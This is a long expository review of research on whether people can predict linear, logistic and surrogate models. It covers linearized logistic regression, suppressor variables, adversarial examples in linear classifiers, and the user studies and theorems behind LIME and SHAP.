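In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this. They compared logistic regression with a version that has the same inputs and number of weights but replaces the S-shaped curve with straight pieces.

The weights of a logistic regression act on the odds of an outcome, not directly on its probability. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising an input by one unit multiplies the odds by e^w, where w is the input's weight and e is about 2.718. If the weight is ln 5, or about 1.61, the odds become five times as large.

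Suppose a model with this weight puts Alice's risk of some bad outcome at 0.10 and Bob's at 0.25, and the input goes up by one unit for both.

- **Alice:** Her odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.556, and converting back to a probability gives 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357.
- **Bob:** His odds are 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.667, and converting back gives 1.667 / 2.667 = 0.625.

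The same weight and the same change add 0.257 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's. If a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high, only Bob is now high-risk. Neither could have seen this from the weight without doing the conversion.

The linearized model uses the same weighted sum, including the constant, but turns it into a probability with

probability = 0.5 + (weighted sum) / 5.2

and replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Its graph has three straight pieces: flat at 0, sloping upward, then flat at 1. A weight of 1.61 now adds 1.61 / 5.2 = 0.31 to the probability from any starting point on the slope. Starting from the same risks as before, Alice goes from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56, so Bob again becomes high-risk and Alice doesn't. (Strictly speaking, the linearized model would also give them slightly different starting points, about 0.08 and 0.29, but the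 step is the same.)

The number 5.2 comes from the three-piece line that fits the S-shaped curve with the least squared error. Dervovic and colleagues proved that this choice is best for every logistic regression, so a bank could convert an existing model without retraining it. On their credit and bankruptcy datasets, the conversion hardly affected how well the models ranked risky cases above safe ones, but it made the probabilities somewhat less reliable.

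The long version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* describes a survey testing whether people could predict the linearized version better. The researchers sent it to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, received 46 responses and analyzed the 36 from people who had completed the training examples and enough of the questions. Each question showed the weights of a two-input logistic regression and of its linearized version, along with values for the two inputs and both models' outputs. One value then changed, and participants had to say whether each output would go up or down and by how much. For the amount, they could choose about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or "don't know". Three training examples had shown them how each model behaved, but they didn't know what kind of model either one was or that the two were related.

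In one question, the first input rose by 3.455. Its weight in the linearized model was 0.058, and multiplying the two gives the answer, 0.20. In the logistic model the weight was 0.301, and the same rise takes the output from 0.088 to 0.214, a change of about 0.13, so the closest option is 0.1. Another question used the same two models and the same rise, but from a higher starting point. The linearized model's output again rises by 0.20, while the logistic model's goes from 0.686 to 0.860, a change of about 0.17, so the closest option is now 0.2. The logistic model's first answer therefore can't be reused for the second question.

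Participants were much better at predicting the size of the change for the linearized model than for the logistic model. Their success rate was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Most responses for the linearized model were correct. For the logistic model, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few responses were correct.

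The advantage was only 0.03 to 0.16 for predicting the direction of the change. This makes sense because the S-shaped curve always rises. In either model, a positive weight means that the output goes up with the input, so a person only has to look at the sign. The direction would also be easy to predict in any other model whose output always moves the same way when an input rises, however curved it was.

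Most participants didn't notice how much better they were doing with one of the models. When the survey asked which had been easier to use, most chose neither. Of the rest, 13 chose the linearized model and one chose the logistic model.

### Other explanations for the result

This is the best evidence in these studies that straightness itself helps people predict, because the two models were equally long. But the experiment also changed the units of the weights. A weight is the change in probability per unit of input in the linearized model, but the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in the logistic model, and nobody had told the participants this. Multiplying the logistic weight by the change in the first question gives 0.301 × 3.455 = 1.04, which is impossible because a probability can't change by more than 1. Many participants may have answered "don't know" for this reason.

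A fairer comparison might give a third group the logistic model and a simple rule for converting its weights, such as dividing by 5.2. This rule gives 0.20 on the first question, which is too high, but leads to the right option on the second. If this group did nearly as well as people with the linearized model, most of the advantage would come from the units. If it did much worse, the curve itself would be the problem. The training examples may also have favored the linearized model, since people who learn a relationship from examples tend to expect a straight line.

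The sample was small, and all the participants were volunteers from the researchers' firm. They probably knew more about models than most people who receive a credit decision, so the logistic model might be even harder for the public to predict. The multiple-choice format also hides how far off people's estimates were. Someone who estimated a change of 0.16 could choose 0.2 and get full marks, and a lucky guess counted as much as a calculation.

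The linearized model is also easy to predict only on its slope, where its output is between 0 and 1. When the logistic model gives a probability below about 0.07 or above about 0.93, the linearized one returns exactly 0 or 1. This happened often in some datasets. On loans from Lending Club, about 80% of predictions from the more elaborate linearized models were 0 or 1. For a borrower with an output of 0, raising an input by one unit might change nothing, or it might bring the total onto the slope. The borrower can't tell which from the output and has to calculate the weighted sum.

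### Straight and curved effects in additive models

The logistic regressions in this survey had one curve, applied after everything was added up, while an additive model can have a curve for each input. Predicting an additive model's output takes as many additions as predicting that of a linear model with the same inputs, so any extra difficulty comes from reading the curves.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, describe a trade-off between a model's accuracy and the mental effort of understanding it. In their comparison, accuracy and effort are both lowest for a linear model with few inputs and highest for a fully curved additive model. Their method, COGAM, mixes straight and curved effects to get most of the curved model's accuracy with less effort.

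They estimated the effort from the number of "visual chunks" in a graph, roughly the stretches between changes of direction. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from the researchers' university, they adjusted this estimate to match how long people took to read the graphs. They then ran a controlled study comparing the three kinds of model, testing how well people remembered the explanations and could apply them to new cases. COGAM reduced mental load.

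Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied what makes a curve seem difficult. They took 144 graphs from additive models trained on real data and removed the labels so that people would judge only the shapes. The 57 participants had passed a test of reading line graphs that another 26 people failed. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how much mental effort it took to read each graph they were shown, and at least 12 people rated each graph.

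The number of "kinks" (peaks and valleys) in a graph explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. It did better than the other measures tested, including the length of the line and the degree of the simplest polynomial that fits it. Polynomial degree is closer to a test of straightness, since a straight line has degree 1 and more complicated curves need higher degrees. How tiring people find a graph therefore seems to depend more on changes of direction than on curvature itself. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off has no kinks, just like a straight line. A convex curve has at most one valley and no peaks, so it should also seem fairly easy.

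These ratings measure how hard a graph feels, which may differ from how well people can predict with it. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression has no peaks or valleys, so by the kink count it is as simple as a straight line. Yet the participants at JPMorgan Chase, who had weights and a few example outputs but no graph of the curve, could rarely say how far the output would move along it. With the graph, they could have found Alice's and Bob's starting points, moved the same distance right from each, and read off the new risks without calculating odds.

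## Why a fully known linear model can still surprise people

Much of the error in these experiments came from arithmetic that people skipped or got wrong. But a linear model can also surprise someone who has every weight and a calculator if the model has thousands of inputs, if the inputs are correlated, or if each input is the result of a complicated calculation.

### Small changes to many inputs

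An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that linear behavior is enough to cause the problem when each input has many dimensions. Researchers had earlier attributed it to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks.

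Suppose nobody may change any input by more than a small amount ε. The score of a linear model then rises the most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by as much as 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. Changing only one pixel by 0.01 typically moves the score by just 0.0001. If the model outputs "yes" whenever the score is above 0, the combined change can raise an image's score from −0.5 to 0.5 and change the output to "yes".

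Experience with ordinary noise doesn't prepare people for this. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. The coordinated change moves the score a hundred times as far, though every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction. People can still read digits altered this much. The shifts followed the signs of the weights exactly, yet the researchers thought that a person looking at the pattern of shifts wouldn't readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

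The same arithmetic can also help a person avoid being surprised. In the 10,000-pixel example, the absolute weights add up to 100, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, the score can't change by more than 100 × ε. Adding up the weights is therefore enough to find the exact worst case, and the limit holds for every image and every change of that size. A person who only compares the two pictures by eye and sees no difference will probably wrongly predict the same output for both.

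### How the linear explanation has fared

Researchers soon objected to the argument as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score may also grow with the number of inputs, in which case the change is no larger relative to the score. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the test images took about the same change per pixel at both sizes.

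They also built a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so the most efficient way to change its answer was to turn the black half gray and then white, which anyone can see. This shows that having many inputs isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) still lists having many inputs as a potential cause for linear classifiers, but adds that small changes can flip the answer if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

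For deep networks, the explanation assumes that the network behaves almost linearly between an image and its altered version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this by calculating exactly where a ReLU network switches from one linear formula to another along the line between the two images. The line crossed many linear pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250%. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more linear, with up to five times fewer pieces.

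Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on what causes adversarial examples and proposed that superposition may be a major cause, or even the main one. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. The calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues remains correct for linear models, but few of its critics would now accept it as a full explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks.

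### Inputs that cancel out noise

With correlated inputs, even a formula with two weights can mislead. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

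x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the best formula for recovering the signal s is x₁ − x₂. The weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ has as much weight as x₁, although x₂ alone carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it improves the estimate by removing noise from another input.

If the signal is 3 and the heartbeat is 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and the output is 3. If someone then changes the second reading to 6 and leaves the first alone, the output falls to 2, as the weight of −1 implies. The weight lets people predict exactly how the output changes when x₂ alone changes. People go wrong when they infer from the weight that the second sensor picks up the brain signal, or that a high reading there indicates a weak signal.

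The same mistake can lead to a wrong prediction about the model. If the heartbeat itself rises from 5 to 6, both sensors detect the change, so they now read 9 and 6 and the output is still 3. A person who hears only that the heartbeat has risen by 1, and applies the weight of −1, will predict 2. To predict the output correctly, they need to know which inputs change together as well as the formula.

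Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical version. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. If normal pressure rises by half a point per year, the model's score might be

score = (blood pressure) − 0.5 × (age)

Adding ten years to a patient's age and leaving the blood pressure unchanged lowers the score by 5. But patients who are ten years older have blood pressure 5 points higher on average, so their average score is the same. Someone reading the formula might think it shows that old age protects against the disease. The negative weight on the number of rooms in the eight-input apartment model could be misread in a similar way.

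Suppressors can also have positive weights, even larger than those of the informative inputs. In another example from the 2013 paper, the first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first, and its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct answer.

To see how misleading weights can be in a larger model, the researchers simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each and trained logistic regressions to detect a signal. The correlation between the weights and the signal's true pattern across the sensors was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how the researchers restricted the weights during training. All the models gave large weights to a corner of the sensor grid that contained no signal.

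The 2013 paper's remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. In the heartbeat example, this gives a positive number for x₁ and zero for x₂. In the simulation, the resulting patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns. A neuroscientist needs the covariances to locate the signal, but predicting the model's output still requires the original weights. Applying the covariances as weights of 1 and 0 to readings of 8 and 5 gives 8 instead of the correct output, 3.

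*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the widespread belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That is right if interpreting a model means learning from its weights which inputs are related to the outcome. The model's output is still easy to predict from its inputs, because the formula, x₁ − x₂, is a single subtraction.

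Lipton also notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on the model's other inputs. In a hypothetical example, the baseline risk is 10%, frailty adds 20 percentage points, and vaccination subtracts 5. If 80% of vaccinated people are frail but only 20% of unvaccinated people are, the average risk is 21% among the vaccinated and 14% among the unvaccinated. The weight on vaccination is +7 in a model with no other inputs and −5 in a model that also includes frailty. Each weight is how much vaccination changes that model's prediction, but only −5 is the vaccine's actual effect in this example.

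### Inputs that people can't read

Lipton also argues that a linear model can have more opaque inputs than a neural network. Networks often work on raw or lightly processed data, such as a patient's hourly heart rate. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features, which researchers calculate from the raw data, to be equally accurate. Lipton cites work on clinical records in which linear models could approach a network's performance only with features that no longer had an intuitive meaning.

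A model that is linear in its features can be nonlinear in the data used to compute them, even when the features are simple. For example, a risk score might include the term 0.1 × (highest heart rate of the day − lowest heart rate of the day). The score is linear in this difference, but not in the individual heart-rate readings. If the day's readings range from 60 to 110, raising the 3 p.m. reading from 80 to 90 doesn't change the score, while raising the highest reading from 110 to 120 adds 1. Someone predicting the score from the readings therefore has to predict a nonlinear model. A standard neural network classifier has the same form, since it computes complicated features and then applies a linear step.

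This doesn't make the network easier to predict. A doctor may understand every hourly reading and still have no idea what the network will output. Lipton's argument is also conceptual and wasn't tested on people. But it does show that we learn little from knowing a model is linear until we know what its inputs are and whether the person has access to them.

In *ML Interpretability* (2022), the philosopher Tim Räz defends linear models against part of this criticism. Räz asks what makes linear models and decision trees interpretable, and considers only whether people can grasp the function from inputs to outputs. One way to grasp it is to see how the output changes when an input changes, so this notion of interpretability is close to simulatability.

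Räz points to the form of a linear function, in which each weight is the effect of one input, the effects add up, and a given change has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves around one point therefore knows how it behaves at every other point. This isn't true of trees, because a tree's output in one region doesn't determine its output in the next. People understand a tree by seeing how a short series of yes-or-no questions divides the possible inputs into regions, each with a single output.

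Räz finds no mathematical property that explains why both linear models and small decision trees would be interpretable. Small trees are generally not linear or continuous, and their output may rise and then fall as an input increases. The only functions in both families are constants, which return the same number for every input. If trees are interpretable, linearity can't be necessary for interpretability.

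Lipton objects that large linear models are hard to follow. Räz replies that every kind of model gets harder to grasp as inputs are added. Räz accepts that weights can depend heavily on the choice of inputs and that engineered features may make a model harder to interpret, but sees these as problems with using a model to understand the world, not with understanding the model itself. This reply works well for the flu and heartbeat examples, where the formula's output is easy to predict and only the conclusions about the world are wrong. It works less well for engineered features, because a patient who wants to know how a lower heart rate would affect the score needs to understand the features to predict the model at all.

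### Whether sparsity does the work

One possible response to these problems is to use a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, with inputs that people already understand. Räz notes that statisticians build sparse models partly to keep them interpretable when there are many possible inputs. Sparsity helps more with some of these problems than with others.

A sparse model can be as sensitive to small changes as a dense one. Five inputs with weights of 20 have the same total absolute weight as 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01, so changing each of the five by 0.01 still moves the score by 1. But a person can see the five large weights and expect a large response. A sparse model can also contain suppressors, as x₁ − x₂ does with only two inputs. In the brain-signal simulation, the logistic regression that favored sparse weights had a correlation of only 0.65 with the true pattern.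 Sparsity also doesn't make obscure inputs meaningful, so choosing familiar inputs is what helps there.

Sparsity helps people predict a model mainly by shortening the calculation, which doesn't require linearity. The formula x₁ × x₂ is neither linear nor additive, but people can easily work out that inputs of 4 and 5 give 20. Both apartment models were linear, yet people predicted the shorter one better.

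Linearity helps when a person already knows a model's output and wants to predict how changing one input will affect it. In a linear model, they can multiply the change by that input's coefficient and ignore the other inputs. In x₁ × x₂, one more unit of x₁ adds 5 if x₂ is 5 and 50 if x₂ is 50, so they have to check x₂ each time. The shortcut saves more work as the number of inputs grows, because even a 200-input linear model requires only one multiplication. But people have to notice the shortcut, and many participants in the worksheet experiment apparently didn't.

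## Weights, rules and linear summaries of nonlinear models

Most models in use are not linear, but researchers can fit a linear model, called a surrogate, to imitate a nonlinear one. A person could then try to predict the nonlinear model by predicting the surrogate. This can fail because the surrogate doesn't match the model, or because the person can't predict the surrogate.

### One formula, two formulas or thousands

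Ordinary linear regression can fit a surrogate for all inputs. It finds the weights that bring the surrogate's outputs closest to the complex model's predictions on many examples, with those predictions taking the place of the true answers. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) fitted a surrogate to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest estimated house prices in King County, Washington, from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. The surrogate's estimates differed from the forest's by $68,400 on average.

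A local surrogate only has to match the model near one input. The best-known method for fitting one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that gives the closest versions the most influence. For a text, the altered versions are copies with some of the words removed. As Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, writes it, LIME chooses the numbers φ that minimize the sum, over all the altered versions z, of

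π(z) × (f(z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φₘzₘ)²

plus a penalty on large weights. Here zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't, f(z) is the model's output, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original.

The local surrogates that Bo and colleagues fitted with LIME differed from the forest's estimates by only $32,400 on average, but each one holds only for houses like the one it explains. For a 66-year-old house of 1,500 square feet, the local formula starts at $396,000, subtracts $2,200 per bathroom, $18,000 per thousand square feet and $7,100 per grade point, and adds $190 per year of age. The result is within 0.1% of the forest's estimate of $336,000. For a new house of 4,000 square feet with four bathrooms and a grade of 10, the same formula would give about $244,000, less than for the small old house.

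Bo and colleagues also tried a compromise, with one formula for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones. A bathroom adds $16,000 in the first formula and $57,000 in the second. The average error fell to $48,500, but people now had ten numbers to remember instead of five. In the "incremental" version, people learn the formula for smaller houses and then only what changes for larger ones. A thousand square feet adds $95,000 in a smaller house and $120,000 more than that in a larger one. A penalty during fitting keeps as many of these changes as possible at zero. The average error for the incremental version rose to $53,800.

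The researchers then gave each of 160 people one of the four kinds of explanation. In each of 30 trials, participants estimated the price the forest would predict from memory, estimated it again with the explanation on the screen, and then saw the forest's actual output. The table shows their average errors.

| Explanation | From memory | Explanation visible |
|---|---|---|
| One formula for all houses | $270,100 | $145,100 |
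| Average of the other three kinds | $172,600 | $66,000 |

Participants who could see the explanation could also see the price it gave and copy it. The results in the right-hand column therefore depend heavily on how well each surrogate fits the forest. When participants worked from memory, their errors were several times larger than the surrogates' own, so most of the error came from recalling and using the formulas.

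The shortest explanation, a single formula, wasn't the easiest to use from memory. When participants estimated the explanation's own output, those who had learned the single formula or the local ones were off by $231,600 on average, compared with $134,200 for the two groups with a pair of formulas. The size of the constant may be part of the reason. The single formula adds several large amounts and then subtracts about $1.04 million, so a small mistake in a remembered weight can cause a large error in the price.

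The incremental version was about as accurate as two separate formulas but faster to use. People who had learned the incremental version or the single formula averaged 47 seconds per estimate, while the other groups averaged 56. Both versions with two formulas also worked better than local explanations for the larger houses. These participants were probably better than most people at reading a table of weights, because 336 others had failed the screening questions.

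### Weights against rules

A decision tree can also serve as a surrogate. Slack and colleagues found trees easier to work through than logistic regressions, but in their study the tree was the model itself. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim used both as surrogates for small neural networks. One network classified wines as high or low quality, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six measurements.

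The study had 340 participants and more than 27,000 trials. Each participant learned the weights of a logistic regression, the rules of a decision tree, or a random mixture of the two. In 40 forward trials, they predicted which of two answers the network would give. In 40 counterfactual trials, they changed one measurement with a slider to try to flip the network's answer. Participants could see the explanation on the screen in some trials and had to recall it in others.

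The researchers chose the cases so that both surrogates agreed with the network 90% of the time. In the forward task, a person who followed either explanation perfectly would score 90%, and one who guessed would score 50%. Weights and rules clearly differed in three comparisons:

| Condition | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, forward, from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, forward, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
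| Wine, counterfactual | 43.6% | 26.8% |

When participants had to recall the tree's rules from memory, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no clear difference in either case. Weights may be easier to remember, or participants may have paid little attention to the exact numbers even when they could see them.

The researchers suggest that rules did well on the mushroom dataset because it has more nonlinear relationships and its tree was slightly smaller. But the weights gave the network's answer in 90% of the test cases, so a poorer fit can't directly explain why people using them scored only 65.6%. Most of the shortfall must come from how people used the weights.

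The size of the explanation had no significant effect, whether people were given three weights or six, or a tree with two levels or three. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a model with eight weights much less accurately than one with two. But the apartment participants had to estimate a price, while these participants only had to decide which side of a boundary the total fell on. An explanation's content may also matter more than its length. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* tested decision sets, or collections of if-then rules, and found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did.

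### How people used the explanations

Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while doing the same tasks. Some of those with weights multiplied the largest weights by their values, ignored contributions that looked small, and checked only whether the total was positive or negative. The sign was difficult to judge when the total was close to zero.

Others didn't multiply. They remembered which answer a high value of each measurement favored, checked the sliders for high and low values, and judged the overall balance. One student reasoned that low acidity readings and high alcohol meant the second type of wine. This method uses much less information than the full linear formula contains. It would work about as well for a model with curved effects, as long as each effect always went in the same direction and the inputs didn't interact much.

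Students using rules followed a path through the tree. When they worked from memory, they had to recall a measurement, its threshold and the next branch at each level, and one wrong threshold could send them down the wrong path.

The researchers estimated each strategy's accuracy with a computer simulation of memory and decision-making, rather than measuring it in people. They fitted the simulation to each participant's answers, and its accuracy across conditions closely followed that of the participants. In the simulation, judging the balance was right 73.3% of the time on wine, compared with 48.1% for rough arithmetic. On mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger numbers in the wine data, which are harder to multiply and add mentally.

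In the counterfactual task, some students worked backward from the total. One saw that the total was about 290 and that each unit of mushroom height contributed 90. Dividing gives about 3.2, so the student lowered the height by 4. Without the weights on the screen, students couldn't do this calculation and relied on their impressions. Students with rules usually moved a value across a threshold, either at the top of the tree or at the end of the path. Students with either kind of explanation sometimes repeated an earlier change.

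Moving a value just across one of the tree's thresholds can change the tree's answer, but the network's answer may change at a different value. In the main study, people given rules made smaller changes than people given weights, which may be why they did so poorly on wine. The simulation also succeeded more often when it moved values further past the boundary.

### Tables, film reviews and hotel reviews

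Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses in 39 tests of students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Participants predicted a neural network's answers before and after seeing explanations. On a table of personal data, where the network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 20.1), from a baseline of about 71%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point (interval about −9 to 11). A method that gives rules instead of weights raised accuracy by 5 points on the table and 2 on the reviews, but both gains could be due to chance. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would get the network's answer right.

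One of the film reviews shows how a local linear summary can fail. The network rated the review as positive, and LIME's explanation consisted of a constant of 0.91 and weights for five of the review's words, each smaller than 0.04. An edited version replaced three of these words, changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". According to LIME's weights, removing the three words should lower the total by less than 0.12 and leave the rating positive, but the network rated the edited version as negative. LIME had assigned weights only to words in the original review, so its explanation could not be used to predict the effect of adding "devoid".

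A surrogate for all inputs can cover words that aren't in the text being classified. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested one with 173 participants and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One model was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural language model. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to make the model less confident, watching the model's output change as they typed. During training, they saw highlighted words after each guess, but the test reviews had no highlights.

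None of the explanations clearly improved the guesses. For the logistic regression, accuracy was 53.1% without highlights and 54.5% with highlights based on the model's weights. For BERT, it was 57.1% without an explanation and between 55.7% and 60.5% with one. Participants always guessed before seeing any highlights, so the experiment measured what they had learned about the model rather than whether they could add up visible weights. Even so, this is a poor result for linear models, because participants did little better than chance even though the highlights came from the exact weights.

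The editing results were better. A linear model trained to imitate BERT agreed with it on 88.2% of a large set of new reviews. One group saw highlights from this linear model, plus lists of the 20 words with the largest weights for each answer. On the test reviews, their edits lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points and flipped its answer in 31.6% of cases, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation. LIME didn't help with the test edits. The word lists probably helped because they gave people words to add, and about 18% of the insertions in the test phase contained a listed word.

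Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few links between words and the model's answers without understanding how all the words combine. A few such links are enough to find a change that lowers the model's confidence, but predicting its answer for a new review requires weighing all the words against each other.

### What additive attributions leave out

SHAP, another popular method, uses Shapley values to divide a model's output among its inputs. It starts from a baseline, such as the average output, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Because the order can matter, each input's share is its average effect over all possible orders. A common version, KernelSHAP, calculates the shares with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights π(z).

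In the apartment formula from the first section, suppose the average apartment has 80 square meters and two bathrooms, so the baseline is 580. An apartment with 60 square meters and one bathroom gets 440, which is 140 less. SHAP assigns −100 to the area and −40 to having one bathroom fewer than average. Since the model is linear, a person who knows the average can recover the weight of 40 and predict the effect of any other number of bathrooms. In a nonlinear model, a feature's SHAP value may not show how the output would respond to a different change.

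Suppose one model sounds an alarm only if two warning signs are both present (AND), and another sounds it if at least one is present (OR). Both models output 1 (alarm) for a patient with both signs and 0 (no alarm) for a patient with neither. If the signs are added one at a time, the output rises from 0 to 1 with the second sign in the AND model and with the first in the OR model. Averaged over the two possible orders, each sign gets a share of 0.5 in both models. The shares therefore don't show that removing one sign from a patient with both would switch off the alarm in the AND model but not in the OR model.

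This isn't because linear formulas can't represent AND and OR. If the signs are a and b, and a regression gives all four combinations equal influence, the best linear fits are

AND: −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b
OR: 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

With one sign present, the first formula gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.75. A person who treats anything above 0.5 as an alarm would predict both models correctly in all four cases. The weights are identical, so the two rules differ only in the constant, which a chart of the weights alone leaves out.

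Another way to separate them is to measure the interaction between the two inputs:

f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive sign means the inputs work together, and a negative sign means either can replace the other.

Delaunay tested whether this sign helps with prediction, using language models in place of people. The target was a small language model that read medical notes and decided whether a patient needed immediate care. Its instructions contained planted rules, such as classifying a note with certain code words as immediate whatever the symptoms. Some rules required two code words together, while others required any one of two or three. Four other language models, the simulators, predicted the target's decisions on 55 notes. They received each note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule.

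| Simulator | No explanation | SHAP shares | SHAP shares and interaction signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 |

(The last two columns use SHAP shares calculated from the log-odds of the target's answer.) When signs were added to the SHAP shares, the largest simulator, Gemma4-31B, went from 44 correct predictions to 54. The entire gain came from ten notes that contained only one of the two words an AND rule required. It had gotten all ten wrong with the shares alone, apparently because it treated one code word as enough, which is correct for OR rules. Tev1-4B also had the shares and signs but got only one of the ten right.

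This was a small test with a single target model, and it can't show whether people would use the signs better than Tev1-4B did. The signs also give people more to read, since ten inputs have 45 pairs. Delaunay reduced the number of pairs by calculating interactions only among the five words with the highest scores. An interaction among three inputs may not show up in any pair.

### A theorem about additive attributions

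Additive attributions can also mislead people about a single input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, each input's share is the same as if its curve were the whole model. A linear method can explain any kind of model, including a nonlinear one. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

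Suppose a score depends only on income, in thousands of dollars, and the baseline is an income of 0. In model A, the score equals the income. In model B, the score rises by 1.5 per thousand until it reaches 120 at an income of 80, then falls by 1 per thousand. Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 100 at an income of 100, so any complete method must assign income a share of 100 in both. But if income rises from 100 to 105, the score rises to 105 in model A and falls to 95 in model B.

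The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Suppose a person sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible local behaviors, such as rising and falling. Whatever rule they use, its guaranteed accuracies on rising and falling models can't add up to more than 100%, a total that a coin flip already reaches with 50% on each.

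The theorem is a worst-case result, so a person could still do well on the models they meet in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could show if the output was sensitive to an input, and which way to change that input to raise the output. Both methods did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some tabular datasets, but not on images. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete in general, so it doesn't conflict with Hase and Bansal's positive result for LIME on a tabular dataset.

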